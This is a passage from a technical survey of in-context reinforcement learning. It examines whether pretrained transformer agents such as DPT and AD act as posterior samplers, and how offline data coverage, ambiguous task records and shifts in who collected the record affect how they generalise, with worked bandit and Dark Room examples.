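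Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested the claim directly, using two conditions that every posterior sampler must satisfy. A small example shows what they require. Suppose a bandit has levers A and B, each paying 1 or 0, and every payout probability is equally likely at the start. The record has three pulls: A paid 1, A paid 0, and B paid 1. The probability that A is the better lever is then

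$$\int_0^1 6x(1-x)\,x^2\,dx = 0.3$$

where $6x(1-x)$ is the updated density for A's payout probability $x$, and $x^2$ is the chance that B's is lower. A Thompson sampler therefore pulls A with probability 0.3.

*Sufficient-statistic invariance* means that the sampler's choice probabilities must depend only on each lever's number of pulls and total reward. If A had given a reward of 0 first and 1 second, the sampler would still have to pull A with probability 0.3. Where rewards can take any value, replacing rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 from one lever with 0.5 and 0.5 must not change the probabilities either.

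The *martingale property* says that when an agent imagines future evidence, its probability of choosing an action should stay the same on average. If the agent could expect more evidence to move its choice in a particular direction, it should have moved already. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability 0.3 and imagines pulling A once more, expecting a payout with probability 1/2. A payout would raise its probability of choosing A to 0.4 and a failure would lower it to 0.2, so the average is still 0.3. If it imagines pulling B instead, it expects a payout with probability 2/3. A payout would lower its probability of choosing A to 0.2 and a failure would raise it to 0.5, so the average is again 0.3.

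Chen and colleagues tested DPT on the first condition in three kinds of bandit. They compared its choice probabilities on 5,000 records before and after sorting each record by reward or replacing the rewards while keeping each lever's total the same. They found a difference in all 56 tests. Testing the second condition requires a network that can predict rewards, which DPT can't, so they built two variants: DPT′, which predicts the best action and its reward, and GDPT, which predicts the next action and reward in records made by Thompson sampling. DPT′ failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two of 80. Yet in bandits with continuous rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling.

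Many of the p-values are below $10^{-100}$, but they don't measure the size of the violation. With 5,000 records, even an average difference of one percentage point and a standard deviation of five points would give a p-value of about $10^{-45}$ for a single lever.

The altered records are also unlike the pretraining data. If 25 of 50 pulls paid out, only one ordering in about 126 trillion puts all the failures first, so such a record would almost never appear in pretraining. A version of DPT that ignores order passed the sorting test by design but still failed when the rewards changed. The replacement rewards in that test had a spread of about 0.58, nearly twice the 0.3 in the pretraining data. A true posterior sampler must handle both alterations, but a network could fail these tests and still closely approximate one on ordinary records.

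The martingale test of DPT′ seems to have a more serious problem. DPT′ is trained to predict the reward of the *best* lever, so when it simulates pulling A, it predicts A's reward as if A were the best lever. In the two-lever example, a perfect Bayesian trained this way would predict a reward from A with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, and from B with probability 0.76 instead of 0.67. After one simulated pull, its average probability of choosing A would be 0.29 instead of 0.30. Five thousand repetitions are enough to detect that difference, so even a perfect DPT′ would fail the test. GDPT doesn't have this problem because it learns to predict ordinary pulls. Its failures are therefore better evidence, although they come from a single starting record for each type of bandit and deployment.

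So these networks are probably not exact posterior samplers. This matters for the theory of DPT, but it isn't evidence against their being general learners. A network that executed UCB perfectly would also fail the martingale test, because UCB's exploration bonus makes it switch levers predictably. An exact posterior sampler over 80 Dark Room goals would pass both tests but could never learn a goal outside those 80.

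### Evidence that would separate the hypotheses

A test is useful only if the candidate explanations predict different results. The table lists their predictions for four tests, assuming the agent explores enough to find the relevant rewards.

| Test | Task identification | Family rule | General algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen goal in Dark Room | Return of 0 or 1 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Even levers best, after training in which they never were | Settles on an odd lever | Succeeds | Succeeds |
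| Near square pays 0.3, far square pays 1 | Settles on either | Keeps returning to the first one it finds | Settles on the far square |
| Keys and boxes, after training only on Dark Room | Fails | Fails | Improves |

Rerunning the bandit experiment would take little compute. Researchers could train AD with even levers best in 5%, 1% and then 0% of the training bandits, and state the percentages per task. If the test score stayed high at 0%, practice on rare cases could not explain it.

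Suppose a square next to the start in Dark Room gives a reward of 0.3 per step and a square four steps away gives 1. Settling on the near square gives a return of 6 per episode, and settling on the far one gives 17. An agent that keeps returning to the first reward it finds could stay at 6 indefinitely. AD should be compared with the source algorithm, since AD is supposed to have learned from it how to improve. If the source algorithm reaches 17 and AD stays at 6, AD has learned something narrower than that algorithm. Testing AD in a room with only the 0.3 square would show whether it can respond to the unfamiliar reward at all.

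Tests of whether a network has learned an algorithm should examine its internal computations as well as its actions. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers to imitate three algorithms whose internal quantities can be calculated exactly: a Bayesian method for choosing which data to collect, a version of UCB, and Q-learning. It measured how well the networks reproduced the algorithms' actions, internal quantities and updates to those quantities, and how they behaved on runs longer than those in training. The trained networks did far better than random transformers on every measure. A network using a good shortcut would also beat a random one, so a comparison with the best known shortcut would be more informative.

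In the longer runs, the networks that imitated UCB and the Bayesian method deteriorated less than the one that imitated Q-learning. UCB needs only counts and totals, which can be added up in any order, whereas each Q-learning update depends on the results of earlier updates. The first kind of calculation may be much easier for a transformer to extend to longer runs. If so, success on bandits would be a poor guide to success on tasks with many states.

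The last row of the table is the test that the critic of AD said would be convincing. Success at keys and boxes after training only on Dark Room would be hard to explain without a fairly general algorithm. Failure would be much less informative, because the agent would also face observations and actions that it had never learned to interpret. The answer may also differ between agents trained by the same method, since experiments with AnyMDP, a generator of random tasks, suggest that a network can shift from identifying tasks towards learning them as the number of training tasks grows.

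## What recorded training data leave out

An agent can also fail a held-out test because its pretraining data lacked something, even when the test tasks are familiar. RL² acts in its training tasks, so it can try an action and see the result. AD and DPT learn from records completed before pretraining begins, so they can't check what other actions would have led to. Nearly all the experiments on this problem draw their test tasks from the training distribution, so they show how much the data can hurt performance without any shift in the tasks.

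### Actions without a record

Missing actions are most obviously a problem for methods that estimate values. Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where the maximum is over every action in the next state, including actions that no record contains. Suppose all five actions in the next square of Dark Room are really worth 5, and the records cover two of them well. The network has to guess the other three values from similar squares, and its guesses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Taking the maximum favours whichever guess is too high, so on average it comes out about 0.9 above the true value. An online agent would try the overrated action, collect less than predicted and correct the estimate. Offline, no record contradicts the estimate, and further updates pass the error back to earlier squares.

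Imitation mostly avoids this error because the network learns to choose actions it has seen. For the same reason, it is unlikely to find a better action that is missing from the recorded data.

The problem disappears if the records cover the states and actions that a good policy needs. One remedy is to collect more varied data, and another is to make the algorithm less likely to choose actions with little data behind them. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021), tried both on a simulated four-legged robot that must find a goal hidden on a semicircle. Their agent, BOReL, learns from the training logs of ordinary agents, each with its own goal. One network turns the record into a *belief*, which is an estimate of the current task and its uncertainty. A second network, trained with a value-based algorithm, chooses actions based on the state and the belief.

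They varied where the ordinary agents started, but always tested BOReL from one fixed position. They also tried adding CQL, a cautious form of Q-learning. These are the average returns on new goals from the training distribution:

| Starting positions in the training data | BOReL | BOReL with CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in a large region | 171.8 ± 7.0 | 176.0 ± 10.2 |
| The same region, but never on the semicircle | 102.8 ± 32.7 | 116.6 ± 19.9 |
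| One fixed position | 99.2 ± 27.4 | 112.4 ± 31.3 |

Starting the recorded agents everywhere added about 60 to 70 points. Using CQL added between 4 and 14 points, which is within the reported spread. The data from one fixed position matched the test's starting point exactly but produced no better results than the data that merely avoided the semicircle. Agents trained on the narrower data still learned to search along the semicircle, although probably no agent in the fixed-start data had travelled along it. A value-based method can join pieces of different records into a route that no single record contains, as long as the data include those pieces.

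### When the route gives away the task

Records can cover every useful action and still fail to teach an agent to search. Suppose the goal in Dark Room is either three squares left of the start (task L) or three squares right (task R), with equal probability. The records for each task come from ordinary agents that have mastered it and walk straight to the goal. Every record from L therefore goes left and every record from R goes right, so none shows an agent trying one side and then the other.

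A network trained on these records can identify the task from the first step. A step to the left means the task is L, so the reward adds no information. But at test time the agent produces the record itself. If it steps left, the network will treat the task as L. If the task is really R, the agent will reach the left-hand square and receive no reward. In the training data, every visit to that square came with a reward, so training never determined what the network should do next.

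Dorfman and colleagues call this problem *MDP ambiguity*, after the Markov decision process that defines a task. They define data as ambiguous if one decision process, explored by two different policies, could have produced the records of two training tasks. Here, the two sets of records are also consistent with a single room in which both squares give rewards, and an agent in such a room has no reason to search. Even an unlimited number of records of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity.

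Over two episodes of 20 steps, a good searcher earns an average total of 33, while an agent that stays on whichever side it tried first earns an average total of 18. The good searcher goes left and turns round if it finds nothing. It earns 18 in the first episode if the task is L and 12 if the task is R, then 18 in the second episode. The other agent earns 18 per episode if it first tried the correct side and 0 if it didn't.

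A state and action are *identifying* for two tasks if taking that action in that state gives different rewards or leads to different next states depending on the task. Dorfman and colleagues prove that the data are unambiguous if, for every pair of training tasks, the records of both tasks share at least one identifying state and action. In the example, moving onto the left-hand square is identifying, but only the records from L contain it. The data would meet the condition if the records from R also included an agent moving onto that square and receiving no reward.

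In many task families, the recorded data can tell tasks apart without special effort. When a running robot's reward depends on how far its speed is from a target, almost every step distinguishes one target from another. A constant wind also affects every step. But if a robot must insert a peg into a hole whose position varies, agents trained for different positions will each go to their own hole, and their records may never overlap in the places that would distinguish the tasks.

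One remedy, *policy replaying*, runs each task's trained policy in every task, so that an agent trained on L also walks left in R. This requires access to the training environments, so it suits people who have yet to collect their data. If the tasks differ only in their rewards, and the reward functions are known, *reward relabelling* has the same effect on existing records. It takes a recorded walk to the left in L and calculates the rewards that the walk would have received in R. The data then contain the same walk with and without a reward at the end, so the network has to use the reward to tell the tasks apart.

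Dorfman and colleagues tested these remedies in seven environments. In four of them (a small grid, the semicircle with a simple moving point, the semicircle with the four-legged robot, and a circular room with one hidden exit), tasks differed only in a few places. BOReL did poorly there without the remedy, but with it the agent searched in the first episode and went directly to the goal in the second. On the semicircle without relabelling, the belief settled on the first point of the arc that the agent visited, as expected from the two-goal example. The remedies made little difference in the other three environments, where tasks differed almost everywhere. All the test tasks were held-out tasks from the training distribution, so the results don't show whether the agent would search an arc that had never contained a goal.

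Meeting the formal condition is not enough for a network in practice. For the main results, the recorded agents started anywhere in a large region, so some records should have begun near another task's goal and shown no reward there. With unlimited data, such records would remove the ambiguity, yet BOReL still needed relabelling. Perhaps they were so rare that guessing the task from the route was nearly always right.

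The four-legged robot's data contained another clue to where the goal was. In *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, an earlier version of the work, Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020) explain that ordinary agents could not solve this task when rewarded only at the goal. They therefore trained the agents with a reward for getting closer, then replaced that reward in the records. As a result, the records show the robot heading for the goal before any recorded reward could have revealed the goal's location.

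### Copying a slow teacher

AD has a different problem with its data, because it learns to predict the source algorithm's bad actions along with its good ones. Son, Lee and Kim argue in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) that AD therefore inherits the slowness of ordinary reinforcement learning. For instance, to avoid abrupt changes, PPO's usual settings discourage changing an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update. At that rate, an action with a probability of 0.2 needs nine updates to get above 0.9, even if a single reward has already shown that it is the right one. A model that imitates PPO accurately would repeat this delay, even though its context might identify the goal after one episode.

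Thinning the learning histories, as Laskin and colleagues did, shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. DPT's optimal-action labels remove it because they don't depend on how fast the source algorithm learned. When Lee and colleagues trained AD and DPT on the same PPO runs, DPT did better on the 20 held-out goals in Dark Room. AD imitated the recorded actions, while DPT used the runs as context and took its labels from the policy PPO ended with.

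DPT had a similar advantage in linear bandits, where each lever has a fixed set of features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The records came from a version of Thompson sampling that did not use the features. DPT received no description of the features either, but it clearly outperformed the algorithm that had made its records and nearly matched one designed to use the features. The test bandits were again new draws from the training distribution.

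#### Planning with a model learned in context

Son and colleagues' method, DICP, keeps the imitation and adds planning. The same transformer also learns to predict the next observation, the reward and the remaining return for a given action. An action's effect on the environment doesn't depend on how slowly the recorded agent was learning, so these predictions need not reproduce that delay.

1. The network proposes five possible actions, drawn from its imitation policy.
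2. It predicts the result of each one from the context.
3. It repeats this from the predicted results, keeping the ten most promising paths, for up to eight steps.
4. The agent takes the first action of the best path, observes what happens and plans again.

DICP learned faster on held-out goals than the versions without planning. Training the network to make predictions but not using them for planning gave roughly the same performance as ordinary imitation, so the improvement came from the planning. For AD, planning increases the computation per action from about 6 million operations to 2 billion.

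Planning can only exploit rewards the network can predict. When several paths have the same predicted reward, as often happens in Dark Room, the agent picks among them using the imitation policy. So until it finds the goal, it probably searches much as the source algorithm did. Planning shortens the delay between finding the goal and going there reliably, but it doesn't provide a better way to search.

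The results on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks are mixed. In ML1, training and testing use the same type of task with the object and goal in different positions, so the test tasks are unseen but not of a new kind. Planning raised average success over all 50 types from 75% to 80% for IDT, a variant of AD that makes one high-level decision for every ten actions, and from 68% to 69% for AD itself. Among the 45 types that Son and colleagues list individually, planning improved AD on 15 and made it worse on 18. Success at hammering rose from 8% to 52%, while success at turning a dial fell from 76% to 30%.

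In ML10, which trains on ten types of task and tests on five others, DICP raised IDT's success rate from 36.7% to 46.9%. This is the only planning result that tests new types of task, so it is the most relevant to generalisation. But with five test types, a ten-point gain in the average is equivalent to a gain of about 50 points on one type.

Changing the source algorithm had a much larger effect than planning. Son and colleagues repeated five of the ML1 experiments with another standard algorithm, SAC, in place of PPO. These are the success rates in per cent:

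| Source algorithm | Agent | Reach | Push | Pick and place | Sweep | Insert peg | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | IDT | 100 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 76 | 92 |
| PPO | IDT with planning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 97 |
| SAC | IDT | 85 | 65 | 17 | 4 | 1 | 34 |
| SAC | IDT with planning | 85 | 69 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 36 |

When Son and colleagues switched the source algorithm to SAC, IDT lost 58 points, and planning recovered only 2 of them. They still conclude that their method is robust to the choice of source algorithm, because planning helped on average with both algorithms. They had not tuned SAC for these tasks, so the comparison is unfair to SAC as an algorithm, but it illustrates well what happens when the source data are poor. The planner chooses among actions that the imitation policy proposes, so accurate predictions can't help much if that policy rarely proposes a good one.

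#### Giving more weight to better actions

Another approach changes how much each recorded action counts in training. The Decision Importance Transformer (DIT), which Dong and colleagues designed for data from mediocre policies, multiplies the loss for each action by $\exp(A/\eta)$. Here $A$ is the action's *advantage*, the amount by which its expected future reward exceeds the recorded policy's average in that state. In effect, the network learns to imitate a new policy

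$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_b(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\pi_b$ is the recorded policy and $\eta$ controls how closely the new policy follows it. Suppose the recorded agent took the best of five actions 20% of the time, and that this action has an advantage of 2 while the others have −0.5. With $\eta = 1$, the setting Dong and colleagues used, the new policy takes the best action 75% of the time. With $\eta = 5$ it does so only 29% of the time.

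If the advantages are exact, the new policy is never worse than the recorded one, because its average advantage can't be negative in any state. In practice, DIT has to estimate the advantages. It can't average over several attempts at one task, because the records aren't labeled by task. Instead, it trains two more transformers to estimate future reward from the earlier part of each record, using what they have learned from the other records.

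In Dark Room, unweighted imitation performed poorly online on the 20 held-out goals. DIT started below both DPT and AD but soon overtook them. DIT also beat unweighted imitation on held-out positions for a robot hand and held-out speeds for a running robot. None of these tests used goals or speeds outside the training range.

The Dark Room data were more helpful than their low returns suggest. At each step, the recorded agent followed the optimal policy with a fixed probability $p$ and otherwise acted at random. Dong and colleagues chose $p$ so that the average return was below 30% of the optimum. If the optimal policy always takes the same action in a given square, the records contain that action with probability $p + (1-p)/5$ and each of the others with probability $(1-p)/5$. The best action is therefore the most common one in every square, and the weighting only has to strengthen a bias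 already in the data.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs recorded policies with reasonable returns, and they think it very unlikely that anyone could infer near-optimal actions from purely random records. Actions missing from the records also remain a problem, because multiplying their probability of zero by any weight still gives zero.

Better labels didn't always produce a better agent, either. In the 3D room with coloured boxes, Dong and colleagues trained DPT on the same states as DIT, but labelled each state with the optimal action. They expected DPT's performance to be an upper limit for DIT's. But when the agents had to collect their own records, DPT struggled while DIT gradually improved.

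### What theory guarantees

The main guarantee for supervised pretraining rests on the equivalence between DPT and posterior sampling. Lee and colleagues prove it for a slightly different version of DPT that also reads the states it has visited in the current episode and the actions it chose there. This lets it keep acting on the same guess about the task until the episode ends. The proof also requires three assumptions:

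- The pretraining data have enough coverage for every probability in the argument to be well defined.
- The network fits the pretraining distribution exactly, for every state and every record.
- The recorded agent's actions depend only on what it has observed, and not on any private knowledge of the task. Lee and colleagues call such data *compliant*.

Compliance rules out the clue in the two-goal example. An expert that walks straight to a hidden goal violates it, because the route reveals something the expert knew in advance. A random walker satisfies it, as does policy replaying, which picks a policy without regard to the task. If the data are compliant, training does not encourage the network to infer the task from the route alone. Lee and colleagues prove that any two compliant ways of collecting data with the same coverage lead to the same trained policy.

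From this equivalence they derive a limit on cumulative regret. For $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le \tilde{O}\left(K H^{3/2} S \sqrt{A N}\right)$$

where $K$ is the largest ratio between a task's probability at test and its probability in pretraining, as in the earlier calculation for density shift. The $\tilde{O}$ hides constant and logarithmic factors. The result assumes that the pretraining records sample states and actions uniformly, which is much better coverage than most real records have.

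The bound is useful because it grows with $\sqrt{N}$, more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode must eventually approach zero. But it is far too loose to predict performance in a real test. With 100 squares, 100 steps, five actions, 40 episodes and no shift, the bound is about 1.4 million, ignoring the hidden factors, while the worst possible regret is 4,000. The bound only drops below the worst possible regret after about 5 million episodes, or about 400 million if $K$ is 9.

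An agent that matches a posterior sampler can still explore less well than the best possible agent. In the two-goal example, a posterior sampler picks a side at random and stays there for the whole first episode, then goes to the right place in the second. Its average total is 27, compared with 33 for an agent that turns round when it finds nothing. Dorfman and colleagues designed BOReL to learn to search as the higher-scoring agent does, and it did better over the first few episodes than methods based on posterior sampling.

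For a task that pretraining could not have produced, $K$ is infinite, so the bound no longer limits anything. The equivalence with posterior sampling may also fail. Suppose all the pretraining goals were in the left half of Dark Room, and the agent has searched that half without finding a reward. No pretraining task could have produced this record, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and the posterior that the network is supposed to match is undefined.

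The assumption of an exact fit is also a weakness when every test task was possible in pretraining, because training minimises the average loss over the pretraining distribution. If a certain kind of record occurs once in a million examples, the network can respond to it very badly while barely raising that average. A density shift can make such records common at test. The bound accounts for the shift by multiplying regret by $K$, but it holds only if the network had no errors before the shift.

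Outside the training distribution, then, the theory predicts neither success nor failure.

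## When the record the agent reads differs from the records it was trained on

Context shift, a change in whose behaviour produced the record, can make an agent fail even on a task it practised in pretraining. Online deployment alone can cause this shift, because the agent now reads records of its own behaviour instead of those made by a random walker or a trained expert. *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent's trial episodes can fall outside its recorded training data, which may make its estimates of a policy's value unreliable.

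### Two kinds of evidence in one record

DPT shows most clearly why the source of a record matters. If it fits its pretraining data exactly, its action probabilities are those of a Bayesian who asks which task the record came from:

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto p_{\text{train}}(\tau)\prod_i p(a_i \mid s_i, D_{i-1}, \tau)\; p(r_i, s'_i \mid s_i, a_i, \tau)$$

The first term is the prior, which comes from how often each task occurred in pretraining. The last is the probability of the reward and next state, which depends only on the task. The middle term is the probability that the collector would choose action $a_i$ in task $\tau$, which the network learns from the training records. If a different collector produced the test record, the network still interprets it using the training collector's action probabilities.

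The middle term cancels if the records are compliant, as Lee and colleagues assume in their proof, but not if they came from an expert who already knew the task.

Real networks only approximate this formula, as the audit of posterior sampling suggested, but the formula is still a popular explanation of what they do. *Vintix II* (2026), a scaled-up DPT tested on 46 held-out tasks, assumes that posterior sampling lets its agent correct itself during a test.

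### Nine pulls of A and one of B

Suppose a bandit has two levers, A and B, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The better lever pays out on 60% of pulls and the other on 40%. The training records came from someone who knew which lever was better and pulled it 90% of the time.

The network now reads a record with nine pulls of A and one of B. Before it considers any reward, the odds that A is better are

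$$\frac{0.9^9 \times 0.1}{0.1^9 \times 0.9} = 9^8 = 43{,}046{,}721$$

to one. Rewards are much weaker evidence. A payout from A favours A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to one, and a failure favours B by the same factor. Even if all nine pulls of A failed and the pull of B paid out, the rewards would favour B by only $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to one. The network would still favour A by 746,496 to one.

This is the correct inference if the usual collector made the record. It goes wrong when someone else made it, even though the network practised on that bandit. The next table shows how often each of two ideal networks would name the better lever after reading a ten-pull record. One uses both the choices and the rewards, and the other uses only the rewards.

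| Who made the record | Choices and rewards | Rewards only |
|---|---|---|
| The training collector | 99.9% | 73% |
| Someone flipping a coin | 56% | 73% |
| Someone who pulls the worse lever 90% of the time | 0.1% | 73% |

With ten pulls, any uneven split favours one lever by at least $9^2 = 81$ to one, which the rewards cannot outweigh, so they affect the first network's output only when the split is five to five. The second network does not use the choices, so the change of collector does not affect it, but it loses 27 points on familiar records as a result.

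Online, the first network can become confident in the wrong lever because it treats its own choices as evidence. Its context starts empty, so it picks a lever at random. Suppose it picks A and A fails. The choice counts as nine-to-one evidence for A and the failure as 1.5-to-one evidence for B, which leaves A ahead by six to one. Every further pull of A makes the network more confident in A, whether or not it pays out. If the agent samples its actions from these odds, it has at least an 83% chance of never trying B, even if A never pays out.

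More informative rewards would prevent this. If the better lever paid out 95% of the time and the other lever 5%, one failure would count 19 to one against A, enough to outweigh the nine to one in its favor from having chosen it.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error *self-delusion*. Its simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows which is which. In the training data, the box the expert chooses always contains the prize. When a model trained on this data has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, even though the correct probability is still one half.

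Another simulation used a bandit with five levers. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An imitator that treated its own past choices as the expert's settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs shown. In one of them, it pulled lever 3 19 times out of 20 and collected five rewards, although lever 1 was the best. Those rewards alone favour lever 1 over lever 3 by 19,683 to one. When the imitator also counts its own choices as evidence of what the expert would do, the odds become about 31 billion to one in favour of lever 3.

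The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as *interventions*, a term from the theory of causation for changes imposed on a system from outside. The expert's choice depended on which lever was best, so it is evidence about the levers. The imitator's choice didn't, so it isn't. With $\theta$ for the hidden task and $o$ for the outcome, the two calculations are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

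$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

where $\text{do}(a)$ marks the action as an intervention. The second drops the factor for the choice, so in the two-lever example each pull would count for only 1.5 to one. An imitator that used it in the five-lever bandit was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three runs. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the size of the error follows from the arithmetic.

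#### Training an agent to ignore its own choices

Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure called *counterfactual teaching*:

1. The agent predicts what an expert would do, without knowing the task.
2. It samples an action from this prediction and carries it out, and the action and its outcome go into the record.
3. The expert, who knows the task, gives the action it would have taken.
4. The loss depends on the probability the agent gave to the *expert's* action.

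The record contains the agent's own actions, which it chose without knowing the task, so training does not teach the network to treat them as clues to the task.

DPT's pretraining is similar to counterfactual teaching in that an uninformed walker makes the record and an informed expert supplies the label. In theory, then, DPT trained on random records avoids self-delusion. But counterfactual teaching also trains the network on the kind of record it will produce at test time, which a random walker may rarely produce.

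AD's source algorithm starts with no knowledge of the task, but late in training its weights hold what it learned over many episodes. If AD's context covers only the last few episodes, the source algorithm's actions can reveal things that nothing in the context explains, as an expert's actions would. AD's records are fully compliant only if the context reaches back to the start of the learning history.

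Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can answer questions during training. Ortega and colleagues left open what to do when the only data are recorded demonstrations of unidentified tasks. If the recorded expert went left and the agent samples "right", the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with "right" may come from a different task, and collecting more recordings doesn't solve this problem.

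Always ignoring choices isn't ideal either, because if an expert made the record, the expert's choices are good evidence. The two-lever network was right to use them in that case. An agent that reads both demonstrations and its own attempts would have to know who took each action. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an observed action and an intervention as different symbols. A history of three binary events then has 64 possible forms instead of 8, and the network must learn how to respond to each.

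### Changing the record and keeping the task

Lee and colleagues trained a second version of DPT, called DPT-Exp, on bandit records that contained extra pulls of the best lever, and this changed the algorithm it learned. When they tested both versions on records with varying shares of expert data, the ordinary version behaved like Thompson sampling. DPT-Exp behaved like LCB, a rule that picks the lever with the highest *lower* confidence bound and therefore tends to avoid levers with few pulls. The formula above predicts a similar preference for frequently pulled levers, because in DPT-Exp's training data such a lever was probably the best one.

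In Lee and colleagues' Dark Room comparison, DPT was near-optimal on held-out goals when given an expert's record, but scored only 61.5 with random ones. Context shift can't explain the lower score, because the random records were like those in DPT's pretraining. They probably contained less information. The best possible average is about 92, so one would expect a score of 61.5 if two-thirds of the random records included the goal and DPT earned nothing with the rest. AD also did well with expert records, but did worse than DPT with random ones. Lee and colleagues explain this by AD's training, which teaches it to improve on the policy in its context but not necessarily to reach the best one.

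*Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) isolates context shift better. It tests agents that compress a record into a summary of the task and act on it. For each test task, the experimenters collected the record with a policy trained on an arbitrary task, so an agent might have to infer a robot's target speed from a record of a robot trained to run at a different speed. This setup is close to the last row of the two-lever table.

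Every method did worse with these records. On the running robot, two earlier methods, Offline PEARL and FOCAL, almost failed to infer the task, even though nearly every reward in the record depended on the target speed. In training, a robot's speed was probably about as good a clue as its reward, so the networks may have relied on it. A version trained with the true task labels did not get worse on the running robot, which suggests the task could still be inferred from the records.

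Moeini and colleagues report in their survey that methods pretrained with expert demonstrations often do much worse when they read suboptimal records. They count DPT among these methods, but the description fits DPT-Exp better, because the Dark Room version of DPT was trained on random records and handled them reasonably well.

#### Ignoring who collected the record

Ma, Zhong and Wang (2025), in *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most offline methods are vulnerable because they learn approximate Bayesian inference for the training distribution. Their alternative, BATI, uses a model of the environment and looks for the task that best explains what happened after each action. In the notation used here, this amounts to

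$$\hat\tau = \arg\max_\tau \sum_i \log p(r_i, s'_i \mid s_i, a_i, \tau)$$

This formula leaves out the collector's habits. It also leaves out the prior, so BATI has no built-in preference for tasks that were common in training. Ma and colleagues report that BATI interpreted unfamiliar records well on simulated robots and outperformed other methods, even with considerable noise in the environment.

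BATI can't make up for evidence missing from the record. The collector still determines which states the record covers, and if it never went near the goal, every untested goal location fits the data equally well. The model must also be accurate for state-action pairs that the original collector rarely tried, which have the least training data.

Other methods keep a learned summary of the task but try to remove traces of the collector from it. *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this by minimising the mutual information between the summary and the behaviour policy. Like the rewards-only network, such a method could do worse on familiar records, where the collector's choices were a useful clue.

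Context shift doesn't always make performance collapse. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) gave its agent ten recorded trajectories per task, all collected by other policies, and reports that the agent maintained strong performance compared with DPT-style methods given the same records. The test was harder the more those policies differed from the ones that collected the training data.

#### Adversaries in the Dark Room

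Dong, Hsu and colleagues add disturbances to pretraining in *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation*. Their method, ICAG, gives each training task several variants in which an adversary interferes with the agent's actions, and labels each variant with its own optimal actions. On held-out Dark Room goals, ICAG beat the comparison methods whether the record provided was random or expert. In online tests, it had the highest returns, especially when disturbances were more frequent or came from an unfamiliar distribution.

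Only the comparison of random and expert records changes the record without also changing the task. The adversary changes the task by altering what happens after an action, and it changes the record because a disturbed agent visits different squares. The online results are good evidence that ICAG can handle disturbed environments, but they can't show whether it can handle unfamiliar records.

A more directly relevant variant, ICAA, lets a pretrained model act in the disturbed environments, then retrains it with its early attempts as context and actions from later, more successful attempts as labels. The model therefore trains on records it produced itself, as in counterfactual teaching, without needing an expert to supply the labels.

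#### Taking over from a stranger

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, studied a related failure in ordinary agents, which have no record to read. They let one trained agent control a simulated robot, then switched control mid-run to another agent trained on the same task. They trained ten agents with each algorithm, took starting points only from each agent's most successful runs, and counted a run as a failure if the robot fell.

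On Humanoid, a two-legged robot, PPO agents failed in 3.9% of cases when they continued from their own states, but in 81.6% when they took over from other PPO agents. For SAC, the figures were 0.9% and 38.0%. Agents that had learned different postures had to correct the posture they inherited without losing their balance. On a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, no combination of algorithms failed more than about 10% of the time.

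PPO variants trained to resist disturbed observations still failed in 77% of handovers between Humanoid agents of the same type. Training SAC agents by restarting them from states in their own earlier runs helped more, cutting failures by more than two-thirds in most settings.

These tests change the agent's starting state but not its context. An in-context learner that took over halfway through an unfamiliar agent's run would receive both that agent's state and its record. Experimenters could separate the effects of the two by keeping the state and replacing the record with one from a collector familiar from training, as long as both records came from the same task.

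### Crossing the task with the record

An ordinary held-out test can change both the task and the kind of record, so you can't tell which change caused a low score. A two-by-two design tests the agent on familiar and new tasks, each with records from a familiar collector and from a new one. The table gives hypothetical results for two agents, as percentages of the best possible return.

| Task | Collector | Agent X | Agent Y |
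|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 95 | 95 |
| Familiar | New | 30 | 93 |
| New | Familiar | 90 | 35 |
| New | New | 25 | 30 |

Comparing only the first and last rows would show nearly the same failure in both agents. The middle rows show that X can handle new tasks but not new records, and Y the reverse. More varied training tasks might help Y, but X needs more varied records or a method like BATI. An agent that did well in both middle rows and failed only in the last could handle either change but not both together, and testing each change separately would not reveal this.

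The Dark Room comparisons of random and expert records cover only the two rows for new tasks, because all their goals were held out from training. The relay tests use a familiar task throughout.

The comparison is fair only if the records are equally informative. In Dark Room, the familiar collector could head for the goal, while the new collector heads for some other square and crosses the goal on the way. If every record contains exactly one rewarded step, an agent that uses the rewards can locate the goal in all four conditions. Otherwise, the new collector might look harmful only because it found the goal less often, as the random walker probably did in Lee and colleagues' test.

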